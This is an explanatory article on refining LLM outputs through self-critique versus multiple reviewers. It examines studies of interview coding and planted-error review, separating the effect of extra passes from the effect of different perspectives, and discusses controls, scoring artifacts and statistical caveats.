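# Self-refinement and multi-reviewer refinement of LLM outputs: separating the effect of extra passes from the effect of different perspectives

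## Self-refinement, multi-reviewer refinement and what differs between them

A large language model (LLM) generates text in reply to a prompt. Its first reply, the draft, is often worse than what the same model can produce by revising it. Two families of methods try to improve the draft without further training. In self-refinement, the model that wrote the draft also critiques and rewrites it. In multi-reviewer refinement, two or more reviewers critique the draft, and the revision draws on all their critiques. The reviewers may be copies of one model or different models.

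The case for using several reviewers rests on an analogy with human editing and peer review, where different readers notice different faults. But three reviewers also generate more text than one, and their reviews have to be combined. If the final text scores higher with a panel than with a single reviewer, the cause may be the different perspectives or the extra work, and comparing the two methods alone doesn't show which.

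### One model as writer and critic

Let x stand for the task, y for the current text and M for the model. Self-refinement uses three kinds of model call:

- draft: y₀ = M(task prompt, x)
- critique: f = M(critique prompt, x, y)
- revision: y′ = M(revision prompt, x, y, f)

A pass is one critique followed by one revision. The revised text y′ then replaces y in the next pass. The loop ends after a fixed number of passes, or earlier if a critique contains no suggested changes. This is essentially the notation of *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025).

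*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced self-refinement in its now standard form, in which one model writes a draft, critiques it and revises it. The paper compares this loop to how people revise, using the example of a message asking a colleague for data. The draft is "Send me the data ASAP", and the revision is "Hi Ashley, could you please send me the data at your earliest convenience?" The critique between them might be that the draft is too curt and should greet the colleague by name and be phrased as a request. The model's prompts contain worked examples of critiques that point to a particular phrase and propose a particular change. In practice, the revision prompt also includes every earlier version and critique, so later passes have more context than earlier ones.

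Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks, from dialogue replies to school mathematics, with three OpenAI models and at most four passes. They reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points, but scoring and the size of the gain varied widely between tasks. GPT-4's score on dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6. These figures are the shares of head-to-head preferences for the draft and the refined reply, so they add up to 100 and the difference between them is a margin of victory. In mathematics, the share of problems GPT-4 solved rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's critique of its own mathematics was that everything looked good, an early sign of a weakness that later work on self-revision examined at length.

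The main baseline throughout was the unrevised draft. This comparison can show that the loop helps on a task, but not which part of it helps. Madaan and colleagues partly addressed this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method and keeps the rest. On a task of making programs run faster, ChatGPT's drafts scored 23.9. Rewriting with no critique gave 24.8, rewriting after a vague critique ("improve the efficiency of the code") gave 26.0, and rewriting after a specific one gave 27.5. The gain is small, but most of it depended on having a critique with some content.

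They also checked whether the loop wins only because it produces more texts. ChatGPT answered the same prompt four times, without seeing its other answers, and human judges still preferred the refined text to all four. This is useful evidence, but the comparison doesn't control for the number of calls, since each pass takes two and each sample takes one. The number of passes matters too. On a task of writing sentences that contain a long list of required words, the average score rose from 29.0 for the draft to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three passes. A method that runs three passes could therefore beat a method that runs one just because of the extra passes.

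### Several reviewers

With m reviewers, each reviewer j writes a critique fⱼ = Mⱼ(critique prompt j, x, y), where both the prompt and the model may vary with j. A merging step combines f₁, …, fₘ into a single piece of feedback f, and the revision call is the same as before.

The message to the colleague can also go through this procedure. One reviewer looks at tone and asks for a greeting, and another looks at clarity and objects that "the data" could mean several files. A third considers the recipient's schedule and asks for a date in place of "ASAP". The merged note contains all three requests, and the revision reads: "Hi Ashley, could you send me the March survey data by Friday?" This message is better than the one from the single critic, but it may not have needed three reviewers, since one critic told to make three comments might have given much the same feedback.

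Published systems differ mostly in how they merge critiques. In *N-Critics*, Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) pooled critiques from several openly available models, including the drafting model, and gave them all to the drafting model. One of their examples is a trivia question about what a celebrity advertised with the slogan "hello boys". The draft named the celebrity. One critic responded that the answer should be a product, and another that the product was Wonderbra, which the revision then gave as the answer. The second critic had supplied the correct answer, which is much more than a different perspective on the draft.

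In *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the reviewers work separately, and each returns a verdict of accept or reject, a confidence score and reasons. Another model call, the meta-reviewer, reads the reviews, resolves contradictions and decides whether to accept. The author model revises only after a rejection, and it sees the meta-reviewer's summary instead of the individual reviews. In *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers each produce a complete revised version. These versions are not merged, and a human analyst can choose among them. When the outputs are short answers, a program can choose by majority vote, which returns the most common answer.

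### What changes together

Replacing one self-critic with three reviewers therefore alters several things in one move.

| Factor | One self-critic | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | One or a few | The same number, or more if reviewers act in turn |
| Critiques per pass | One | Three |
| Tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) | One critique to write and read | Three critiques to write, and all three to read |
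| Instructions | One general critique prompt | Often a separate prompt for each reviewer |
| Visible context | Often the whole conversation behind the draft | Often only the task and the text |
| Model | The one that wrote the draft | Possibly others |
| Merging or selection | None | An extra model call, a vote or a human choice |

Multi-reviewer refinement can use many more tokens than self-refinement or fewer, so the names of the methods alone don't show which had the larger budget. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini reached 37.67% accuracy with a single-model form of self-revision and 48.33% with their review system, which used about five times as many tokens per question (7,903 against 1,597). Özdemir and Oztop (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving via Tutor-Student Multi-Agent Interaction*, ran both kinds of method on the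 same 100 programming problems with the same small model. Their version of the review system used about 7,300 tokens per problem, compared with about 5,400 for Self-Refine with one pass and 15,300 with two.

Budget matching gives the compared arms the same number of calls or tokens, which removes some of the differences in the table. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that such a comparison should record: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, waiting time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools such as a compiler. No design can hold all six equal, so the experimenter has to declare in advance which ones the comparison matches. Even with equal budgets, the arms can still differ in their instructions, context, model and merging step.

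### Perspective and resampling

A perspective is whatever makes one reviewer differ from another, and it can come from the reviewer's instructions, context or underlying model. Instructions are the easiest to vary. In their work on interview analysis, Lin and colleagues tell one reviewer to favour established theory, another the participants' own wording, and another practical usefulness. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, changes the context by having the same model review a text in a fresh session, where it sees the text but not the conversation that produced it. A change of model is the hardest to interpret, because the new model may also be a better or worse one.

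Two reviews can differ without any of these. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same reviewer with the same prompt and text will write a somewhat different critique each time. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the overlap between reviews of 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors. Overlap was the number of findings two reviews shared, divided by the number of different findings they made in total. Two sessions of the same reviewer overlapped by 52 to 62%, and reviews by two different models overlapped by 37 to 46%.

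So if a second, identical reviewer joins the first, roughly four in ten of their combined findings are made by only one of the two, even though their perspectives don't differ. Some of a panel's added coverage comes from this effect, and a fair test has to subtract it. The lower overlap between different models suggests that changing the model adds something beyond resampling. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Song notes, overlap also falls when one reviewer finds more than the other.

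Studies that plant errors usually report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are real errors. Recall is the share of the real errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. A reviewer who makes four findings in a text with five planted errors, and is right about two, has a precision of 50%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of about 44%. Extra reviewers tend to raise recall because each can only add to the list of errors found, but they can also add false alarms, which lower precision.

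### Subtracting the extra pass

A control arm is a version of the experiment that lacks the factor under test and is otherwise the same. For a perspective, the right control is a matched pass: the same prompt, inputs and number of passes, with the perspective taken out. Together with the unrevised draft this makes three arms, and the total gain splits in two:

total gain = (matched pass − draft) + (perspective − matched pass)

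The first bracket is the effect of one more pass over the text. The second is the difference in score between two arms that differ in one factor, and it is the part that can be attributed to the perspective.

Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 assign codes, short labels for what a passage is about, to interviews with software professionals. Their match rate is the share of the model's codes that closely resemble a code from human analysts. This is calculated like precision, but they avoid that term because a code with no human counterpart may still be a sensible reading. The match rate was 23.6% for the unrevised codes, 32.3% after a refinement pass without a perspective, and 46.9% after refinement with the best of three perspectives. Of the total gain of 23.3 points, the extra pass thus accounts for 8.7, more than a third, and the perspective for 14.6. Without the scores for refinement without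 a perspective, a reader would have credited the whole gain to the perspective.

The sum is correct whatever the arms contain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls a similar split of the gains from multi-agent systems an accounting identity that does not by itself identify causes. The second bracket measures the effect of the perspective only to the extent that nothing else differs between the two prompts, and a prompt with a perspective is usually also longer and more specific. Picking the best of three perspectives after seeing the scores raises the bracket a little further. The control for a whole panel needs as many reviewers as the panel has, all with identical instructions, and the same merging step. A complete experiment needs several such arms.

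A difference between two arms can also be due to chance. A paired test compares the arms on the same items, so that differences in difficulty between items cancel out. For pass-or-fail outcomes the usual choice is the McNemar test, which counts only the items on which the arms disagree. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare programs before and after review. If, for example, the arms disagree on 20 programs and the reviewed version wins 15 of them, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time between two equally good arms. When each arm has run only once, the test cannot measure run-to-run variation, and the same arm, run again with nothing changed, might have won 11 instead of 15.

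## Coding interviews: the same extra pass with and without a perspective

Researchers usually begin analysing interviews by coding them. They divide each transcript into passages, label the passages, and group the labels into sub-themes and themes. Different analysts often code the same transcript differently, so some ask a colleague with no stake in the result to read and challenge their coding, a practice called peer debriefing. Lin and colleagues imitated this practice with language models and also ran the review without the perspective, which provides the matched pass needed for the subtraction. The match rates given earlier come from one of their three datasets, and the results on the other two are quite different.

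### How a reviewer edits the codes

One model call reads the interview, sorts its passages by topic and names each group. A named group of passages is a code. The same call explains what it did and writes a memo on which codes it is most and least confident about and what a human should check. A reviewer, which is another call to the same model with a different prompt, then receives the codes and their passages, the explanation, the memo and the research question. It may not add, delete or reword any interview text, and it has five operations:

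- keep: leave the code as it is
- rename: change the label and nothing else
- reassign: move a passage to another code, or a code to another group
- merge: combine several codes into one
- split: divide one code into several

The reviewer critiques and revises in a single call, so each review is one pass. The perspective gives the reviewer a criterion for choosing between possible labels. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an interviewee who says that whenever a bug turns up, team members start pointing fingers at each other. The theory-driven reviewer might label the passage "Absence of Psychological Safety", after an established concept in team research. The data-driven reviewer stays close to the speaker's words with "Finger-Pointing When Bugs Are Found", and the applied reviewer chooses a label a manager could act on, "Need for Blame-Free Post-Mortem Process".

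The interviews and the human codes come from two earlier studies. For *How Scrum adds value to achieving software quality?*, Alami and Krancher (2022) interviewed 39 practitioners of Scrum, a method for organising software teams. Lin and colleagues treat two of that study's research questions as separate datasets: how practitioners define software quality (ScrumRQ1) and how Scrum helps them achieve it (ScrumRQ2). The third dataset, UCSB, consists of the ten interviews with instructors that Curty, Greer and White (2021) carried out at the University of California, Santa Barbara, for *Teaching undergraduates with quantitative data in the social sciences*.

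### The control and its results

For the control, Lin and colleagues kept the structure of the reviewer's prompt, the five operations and the memo, but removed the perspective-specific framing. They ran the control only with GPT-5 and only on codes, not on sub-themes or themes. The table below gives recall and code diversity as percentages. Recall is the share of human codes that at least one model code matches, and code diversity is the share of the model's codes left after a program removes near-duplicates.

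| Dataset | Arm (GPT-5) | Recall | Match rate | Code diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScrumRQ1 | Draft | 70.6 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| | Control | 70.6 | 32.3 | 15.2 |
| | Theory-driven | 82.4 | 44.4 | 14.3 |
| | Applied | 76.5 | 46.9 | 11.2 |
| | Data-driven | 88.2 | 28.2 | 18.0 |
| ScrumRQ2 | Draft | 80.0 | 47.4 | 22.1 |
| | Control | 85.0 | 59.0 | 14.5 |
| | Theory-driven | 80.0 | 65.5 | 11.6 |
| | Applied | 80.0 | 64.2 | 12.1 |
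| | Data-driven | 85.0 | 53.2 | 18.3 |
| UCSB | Draft | 42.3 | 77.2 | 34.7 |
| | Control | 43.6 | 77.6 | 23.9 |
| | Theory-driven | 35.9 | 77.8 | 25.2 |
| | Applied | 38.5 | 81.7 | 23.0 |
| | Data-driven | 47.4 | 77.7 | 34.2 |

Applied to match rate, with the best perspective in each dataset, the subtraction gives the following, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Total gain | Extra pass | Best perspective | Extra pass as share of total | Average of three perspectives minus control |
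|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScrumRQ1 | 23.3 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 37% | 7.5 |
| ScrumRQ2 | 18.1 | 11.6 | 6.5 | 64% | 2.0 |
| UCSB | 4.5 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 9% | 1.5 |

The extra pass accounts for most of the gain on ScrumRQ2 but almost none of it on UCSB, where the draft already matched at 77.2% and the whole gain is small. Its share of the gain therefore can't be assumed to hold for another task. In their main text, Lin and colleagues use the two Scrum results to argue that an additional pass has value. The full table in their appendix also includes the UCSB result, a gain of 0.4 points, which hardly supports that argument.

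They also write that refinement with a perspective "consistently outperforms" the control, which has no perspective. This holds for the theory-driven and applied reviewers, although the theory-driven one is ahead by only 0.2 points on UCSB. But the data-driven reviewer's match rate is 4.1 points below the control's on ScrumRQ1 and 5.8 points below it on ScrumRQ2.

The last column of the table is therefore a fairer summary than the result for the best perspective. The applied perspective did best on two datasets and the theory-driven perspective on the other, and an analyst with new interviews has no human codes to show which will do best. Picking a perspective at random gives an expected advantage over the control equal to the average across perspectives, which is 7.5, 2.0 and 1.5 points on the three datasets. On that basis, the extra pass accounts for 54% of the gain on ScrumRQ1 and 85%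 on ScrumRQ2. An analyst who reads all three versions may choose better than chance, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

Lin and colleagues did not repeat the runs behind the match rates, so their results allow only a rough estimate of whether these differences are larger than chance. Their five random seeds only shuffle the order in which the program removes duplicates for the diversity score. Their worked example has ten codes for one interview, and if that is typical, each Scrum arm has about 390 codes and each UCSB arm about 100. Treating every code as an independent observation gives a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between two arms) of about 3.5 points on the Scrum sets and nearly 6 on UCSB. The best perspective's lead over the control is then about four standard errors on ScrumRQ1, a little under two on ScrumRQ2 and less than one on UCSB. These figures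 are only a guide, because codes from the same interview aren't independent and all the arms start from one draft. They do suggest that most of the evidence for an effect of perspective comes from ScrumRQ1.

### What raises the match rate

To decide whether two codes match, researchers use a small language model called an encoder to turn each code into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The cosine similarity s of two embeddings lies between −1 and 1, and is higher when the texts are closer in meaning. Lin and colleagues rescale it to (s + 1)/2 and count a match at 0.7 or more, which corresponds to a raw cosine of only 0.4. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), a study of interviews with survivors of firearm violence, required a raw cosine above 0.6, or 0.8 on the rescaled range. The two studies used different encoders, so the cut-offs are not directly comparable. *Position*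 (2025), a paper on analysing clinical transcripts with language models, describes this as a problem across the field, where scores from different embeddings are hard to compare even when the metric has the same name.

Lin and colleagues checked their cut-off of 0.7 by reading pairs of codes that fell just above or below it. This is a reasonable way to test whether the cut-off separates paraphrases from related topics, but it can't show whether the applied reviewer would still outperform the control at 0.75 or 0.8. Testing that requires recomputing every arm's match rate at those values.

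Merging also affects the match rate, because the rate divides by the number of codes the model produced. If three of ten codes match and a reviewer merges four of the unmatched ones into two, three of eight codes now match. The rate rises from 30% to 37.5%, though no label is any closer to a human code. With GPT-5 on ScrumRQ1, the applied reviewer made 2.3 merges per interview, the theory-driven reviewer 1.7 and the data-driven reviewer 0.9, and their match rates follow the same order. Lin and colleagues don't report merge counts for the control.

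This effect is real but probably small. If an interview starts with ten codes, the applied reviewer's 2.3 merges and 1.0 splits leave about 8.7, assuming each merge joins two codes and each split makes two. If the same codes still matched, the match rate would rise from 23.6% to about 27%, but the reported rate is 46.9%. Most of the gain must therefore come from codes that did not match before and now do.

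Renaming is the most likely source of the gains in match rate, as it was the most frequent operation in most settings. The number of renames doesn't explain much, though. On ScrumRQ1 the data-driven reviewer renamed 4.4 codes per interview and the applied reviewer 4.6, yet the match rate rose by 4.6 points with the data-driven reviewer and by 23.3 with the applied one. The two reviewers moved the codes towards different wording. This is good evidence that the perspective changes the output, but labels may also score higher on match rate because their wording resembles the human analysts'.

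The human studies' published findings make this plausible. Alami and Krancher explain the benefits of Scrum through abstract concepts such as accountability, transparency and psychological safety. The theory-driven prompt calls for labels of that kind and discourages "overly descriptive" ones, and the reviewer using it has the highest match rate on ScrumRQ2. If the human codebook uses similar vocabulary, a reviewer can raise its match rate just by adopting that vocabulary. Curty and colleagues aimed to produce actionable recommendations, and with GPT-5 the applied reviewer scores highest on their interviews. This second case is less convincing because, on the same interviews, the data-driven reviewer scores highest with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, and all three reviewers are within two points of one another with DeepSeek-V3.2.

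Human judges could settle whether the new labels are better or only more familiar. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators saw human and model codes for the same interview passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the set that better captured the meaning and addressed the research question. The same procedure would work for comparing the control's codes with the applied reviewer's. Lin and colleagues leave human evaluation of the revisions to future work.

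### Recall and diversity

The reviewers rank differently on recall, the share of the human analysts' codes that the model found. The recall figures are consistent with codebooks of 17 human codes for ScrumRQ1, 40 for ScrumRQ2 and 78 for UCSB, so one code changes recall by 5.9, 2.5 and 1.3 percentage points respectively. By that count, the ScrumRQ1 draft and the control each matched 12 of the 17 human codes, while the applied, theory-driven and data-driven reviewers matched 13, 14 and 15. The extra pass alone therefore did not improve recall on ScrumRQ1, and the best perspective, data-driven, added three codes.

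On ScrumRQ2, by contrast, the extra pass accounts for the entire gain. The draft matched 32 codes, the control and the data-driven reviewer each matched 34, and the other two reviewers stayed at 32. On UCSB, the draft matched 33 codes, the control 34 and the data-driven reviewer 37. The applied reviewer matched only 30, despite having the best match rate there, and the theory-driven reviewer matched 28. On every dataset, the data-driven reviewer has the lowest match rate of the three reviewers but the highest recall, although it only ties with the control on ScrumRQ2.

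On ScrumRQ1, the applied reviewer nearly doubled the match rate but raised recall by only one human code over the draft, so most of the newly matched labels seem to repeat human codes the draft had already covered. Lin and colleagues' matching rule allows any number of model codes to match the same human code. To prevent such repeats, *Position* proposes pairing each human theme with at most one model theme. That would be too strict for codes pooled from 39 interviews, because many people may define quality as the absence of defects and each of those passages needs a code. Even so, a match rate of 46.9% does not mean that the reviewer found nearly half of the analysts' codes, or twice as many as the draft did.

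Diversity falls in nearly every arm, mainly because of the extra pass. In the control, which adds a pass with no perspective, it drops from 25.9% to 15.2% on ScrumRQ1, from 22.1% to 14.5% on ScrumRQ2 and from 34.7% to 23.9% on UCSB. The theory-driven and applied reviewers end within about four points of the control, mostly below it. The data-driven reviewer partly prevents the loss, keeping more diversity than the control on all three datasets and almost all of the draft's diversity on UCSB. Lin and colleagues instead suggest that diversity falls because perspectives lead the model towards more focused, consolidated codes.

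### What else differs between the prompts

Lin and colleagues print the three reviewers' prompts but not the control's, so a reader can't check that the perspective is the only difference. They describe the control in the main text as the reviewer's prompt without the perspective, but in the table's caption as "self-reflection without additional perspectives", which could also mean a model reconsidering its own codes in the same conversation.

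Each of the three printed prompts for reviewing codes lists five evaluation criteria, some of which have little to do with perspective. The theory-driven reviewer must check for clear boundaries between codes and consistency with the research question. The applied reviewer's first criterion is "Direct alignment with research question." The data-driven reviewer has no equivalent criterion, although its opening instruction mentions the research question. The human analysts made their codes to answer that question, so a reviewer that brings the labels closer to it should match more of the human codes, whatever its perspective. This would explain why the other two reviewers beat the control on the Scrum sets and the data-driven one didn't. A control with five neutral criteria, including alignment with the research question, would show how much of the 14.6 points on ScrumRQ1 remains.

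The applied prompt is also the only one of the three that requires the reviewer to list every change, name the codes it kept and give its reasons. The reviewer writes this account after the edited codes, so it may have had little influence on them, but it is another difference between the applied reviewer and the control.

### The arms without a control

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus went through the same reviews but had no matching extra pass without a perspective, so their gains can't be split between the extra pass and the perspective. On ScrumRQ2, DeepSeek's match rate rose from 60.8% to 64.4% with its best perspective. This gain of 3.6 points is less than a third of what GPT-5 gained on the same interviews from an extra pass with no perspective. Qwen's match rate on ScrumRQ1 rose much more, from 37.7% to 55.5% with the theory-driven reviewer, but its recall fell from 70.6% to 58.8%.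 The models also did not always follow the instruction not to delete text. On UCSB, the share of the interviews that DeepSeek's codes covered fell from 39.1% to 29.3% after the applied review.

Lin and colleagues report that perspectives have their strongest effect on sub-themes and themes, but there is no control at those levels. Their evidence is mostly recall, which rose from 40% to 60% for GPT-5's themes on UCSB with the data-driven reviewer. The theme-level recall figures are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten human themes and a gain of two. The match rate of GPT-5's themes fell from 80.0% before review to 64.5% with the theory-driven reviewer, 76.7% with the applied reviewer and 78.1% with the data-driven reviewer. All three reviewers also lowered the match rate of its sub-themes.

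### One reviewer at a time

Each score above is for one reviewer working alone, so the experiment tests how the framing of a reviewer's instructions changes its edits. It can't show whether three reviewers with different instructions do better together than three with the same instructions, because Lin and colleagues ran neither kind of panel.

Their case study gives some reason to run that comparison before crediting a panel with an improvement. In one ScrumRQ1 interview, the draft had a code called "Retrospectives" that mixed the participant's statements with the interviewer's questions, and all three reviewers split it to separate them. If three reviewers with different perspectives independently make the same correction, a reviewer without a perspective would probably make it too. For the code "Process vs product", the reviewers chose slightly different labels. The data-driven reviewer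 wrote "Process and product dimensions of quality", and the applied reviewer wrote "Process- and product-level quality definition".

A panel might help more with recall, because the data-driven reviewer matches human codes that the others miss, at least on ScrumRQ1 and UCSB. But Lin and colleagues report only how many codes each reviewer matched, not which ones, so the three reviewers' combined coverage is unknown. The gains in accuracy can be minimal when agents with different personas discuss codes, as Borchers, Shahrokhian and colleagues found with educational data in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*.

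## Finding planted errors: a second review in the same session and in a new one

Lin and colleagues gave their reviewers different instructions. Reviewers can also differ in the input they receive. A model usually reviews its own text in the conversation that produced it, where the input includes the user's request and the model's earlier replies. In a fresh session, the same model receives only the text. If the conversation biases the review, the fresh session should find more errors. It often takes less compute too, because the model doesn't have to process the conversation again.

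Song tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with planted errors, which give a reviewer a fixed target that interview codes lack. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model put five errors into each artifact (150 in all): a wrong fact, a contradiction, something that fails in practice, a passage that readers could misunderstand, and an omission. For example, one function that counts business days skips Sundays but not Saturdays.

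A program then compared the reviewers' findings with the planted errors. A finding earned three points for naming the right line or one for a nearby line, up to four for shared keywords, and one for the right type of error. A finding with at least two points counted as a match. A reviewer could therefore get credit for naming the right line even if the complaint was wrong. A correct finding about a defect that nobody had planted counted as a false positive.

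### Four arms and two confounds

Claude Opus 4.6 was the reviewer in all four arms:

- same session: the model reviews the artifact in the conversation that produced it
- same session, repeated: after that review, the model reviews the artifact again in the same conversation
- fresh session with request: the reviewer sees the artifact and the user's original request, but not the conversation
- fresh session, artifact only: the reviewer sees nothing else

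With only the first and last arms, a better result in the fresh session would have at least two other explanations. People usually ask for a fresh review after the model has already checked its work, so any second look might help. The repeated arm tests this. Starting a new session also removes the user's request, and a reviewer who doesn't know what the user asked for may judge the text more strictly. The third arm tests this by putting the request back.

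Each arm reviewed every artifact three times. The table gives each run's F1 in percent, taken from the appendix to Song's later audit of the same records.

| Arm | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 25.7 | 28.6 | left out (19.4) | 27.1 |
| Same session, repeated | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |
| Fresh session with request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Fresh session, artifact only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |

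The averages give little support to the idea that seeing the conversation makes a reviewer worse. If the conversation were the main source of bias, removing it should have raised F1. Instead, removing the conversation but keeping the request lowers F1 by 3.3 points, from 27.1% to 23.8%. Removing the request as well raises it by 4.8 points. Song did not test the first difference, and the second is not significant in the later audit, so neither is strong evidence. Still, the best arm's small lead over ordinary self-review could come from hiding the request.

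### What the revision withdrew

In the first version of the paper, Song reported that the artifact-only arm beat all three others, with p-values of 0.008 or less, and concluded that the benefit came from "context separation itself". The tests used only run 1. Song also stated there that the arms ranked in the same order in all three runs, but the artifact-only arm came first only in run 1.

Song then audited the records and found that 92% of the descriptions of findings in the third same-session run appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody can tell whether a model produced them. Excluding that run raises the same-session average from 24.6% to 27.1% and cuts the fresh session's lead from 4.0 points to 1.5. In Song's later analysis, which averages the available runs for each artifact, the exclusion raises the p-value for this lead from 0.021 to 0.26, before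 any correction for multiple tests. The other same-model records also lack raw model output, and Song describes them as unverified.

The only advantage that remains in the revised paper is that of the artifact-only arm over repeated same-session review (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). Song now concludes only that anyone who wants a second review should ask for it in a new session.

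Even this result depends heavily on run 1. The artifact-only arm led the repeated arm by 18.5 points in run 1 and 2.5 in run 2, and trailed it by 0.2 in run 3. The significance test averages the runs and then treats the 30 artifacts as the sample. It can show that the lead doesn't come from a few unusual artifacts, but not that it would reappear in another three runs. The artifact-only arm matched 56 planted errors in run 1, 37 in run 2 and 29 in run 3. With nothing deliberately changed, its results varied by 13.5 points between its best and worst runs, about twice the largest difference between any two arms' averages.

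Language is another confound. The same-session reviewers wrote in Korean, like the conversation they were in, but the fresh sessions often switched to English. Song writes that both fresh arms reviewed in English, but according to the later audit, only the artifact-only arm did so in run 1, in 20 of its 30 reviews. The model may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh sessions, but the matching program looks for keywords from the Korean descriptions of the errors and may miss correct findings written in English. The data aren't enough to determine which effect is larger.

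The wording of the prompts is also uncertain. The review prompt template in *Cross-Context Review* includes the phrase "from a fresh perspective", which does not appear in the prompts Song prints in the audit. According to the audit, the same-model sessions left no record of the prompts they received.

### Scoring the second review alone

Song treats the artifact-only review and the repeated review as two kinds of second review that differ in context, but they also differ in the number of reviews the model has done. The artifact-only reviewer writes only one list of findings, while the model in the repeated arm has already written one before its second review.

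It also changes the instructions. According to the audit, the prompt for the repeated review includes an instruction to check again from the beginning, "focusing especially on parts you did not point out before". A model following this instruction will tend to leave out errors it has already reported. The F1 of 21.7% appears to cover only the second list, so leaving out those errors lowers the score.

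Someone who requests two reviews in one conversation has both lists. In run 1, the two same-session lists together matched 53 of the 150 planted errors (35%), according to Song's audit. The second list alone matched 23% on average. Pairs of artifact-only reviews matched between 45 and 64 errors, depending on which runs are paired. The same-session pair falls within that range, so the advantage of a fresh session is no longer clear when both reviews are counted for each method. These totals ignore false positives, which were more common in the repeated review (4.4 per artifact) than in the artifact-only review (3.1).

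A cleaner experiment would add a fresh session that reviews the artifact twice, with the same second prompt as the repeated arm. Only the original conversation could then explain a difference between the two arms.

### Does a fresh context find different errors?

A fresh session could be useful even without a higher F1 if it found errors that the original session missed. These new findings matter more than the average score when judging the session as a source of perspective, because a second reviewer who finds only the same errors adds nothing.

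In Song's audit, an artifact-only review and a same-session review shared 59.9% of their findings, which is within the 52 to 62% already given for two sessions of the same reviewer. If reviewing without the earlier conversation gave the model a different perspective, these pairs should have overlapped less. In these data, the effect of a fresh context on what the model finds is therefore hard to distinguish from the effect of repeating the same review.

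The experiment may understate the benefit of a fresh context. One argument for starting a new session is that models use long contexts poorly. Song puts a typical working conversation at 50,000 tokens or more, but the artifacts in the experiment came from fixed prompts, so the conversations behind them were probably much shorter. The errors were also planted in separate sessions, so the same-session reviewer had not made them itself. A model that has reached a wrong conclusion over many turns may be harder to correct than one that finds an altered line in its code.

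Song also used the method on the draft of *Cross-Context Review* itself, which is closer to ordinary work. A fresh session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that disagreed with the tables. Another fresh session then found ten errors in the references, including seven entries with wrong or invented author names. Song credits the separate contexts with bringing different perspectives. But the second session was specifically assigned to check the references, and no same-session reviewer received that assignment for comparison, so the instructions explain its findings at least as well as the separate context does.

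### More rounds and more false positives

A follow-up experiment by the same researcher, again with 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors, compared a single fresh review with several ways of reviewing twice. The single review reached an F1 of 0.376. When the reviewer could ask questions, read the author's answers and then review again, F1 fell to 0.303. These scores are not comparable with those of the first experiment, because the matching program had changed and the reviewers reported about twice as many findings.

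The extra round raised recall by about 0.08, or 0.4 of an error per artifact, but it also raised false positives from 5.2 to 8.5. That is roughly eight new false positives for each additional error found, compared with two per error in the first review. Song's later summary, that false positives increased "without improving recall", omits this modest gain.

The false positives have two proposed explanations. A reviewer that has already reported the errors it can easily see may fill the list with weaker complaints because it still has to answer a request for another review. It may also shift its attention from the artifact to the conversation about it and start criticising the author's answers. An early version of the prompt encouraged this by asking the reviewer to verify those answers. Rewording it reduced false positives only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact, so this shift is probably the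 smaller problem. In a pilot with ten artifacts, a third round lowered F1 further, from 0.270 to 0.216.

Neither explanation fits the arm with the worst score, which pooled the findings of two independent reviews of the artifact, each in a fresh session. Recall rose from 0.529 to 0.620, but F1 dropped to 0.263. The second session had no information about the first, so there was no pressure to find something new and no earlier exchange to criticise.

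Much of the drop comes from how the scoring treats duplicates. F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × matched errors / (findings + planted errors)

With five planted errors per artifact, the averages give:

- one review: 2 × 2.65 / (9.3 + 5) = 0.37
- two reviews: 2 × 3.10 / (18.4 + 5) = 0.26

Both results are close to the published scores, so the published F1 counts every finding, including repeats, in its denominator. The pair's 18.4 findings are almost exactly twice the single review's 9.3, as if the two lists had been joined without removing repeats. When both reviewers find the same error, the first report counts as correct and the second as a mistake. Under this rule, listing a single review's findings twice would lower its F1 from 0.37 to 0.22 without adding any new false claims.

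Removing the duplicates gives a fairer comparison. Of the single review's 9.3 findings, 2.65 match a new planted error and 5.2 are false positives, so about 1.5 repeat an error already on the list. Without these duplicates, the single review's F1 is about 0.41. Applying the same correction to both arms shrinks the gap between one review and two from about 0.11 to about 0.06. The remaining gap is a real loss, because the second reviewer still reports more false positives than new planted errors. But the pooled arm ran only once, and in the first experiment a single arm varied by more than 0.11 between runs.

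How the reviews are combined matters as much as how many there are. Keeping only findings that appeared in at least two of three independent fresh reviews gave an F1 of 0.393, slightly above the single review. The follow-up's conclusion that one review round is best therefore applies to rounds in which a reviewer builds on earlier exchanges, and to pooling without removing duplicates. It doesn't show that additional independent reviews are harmful.

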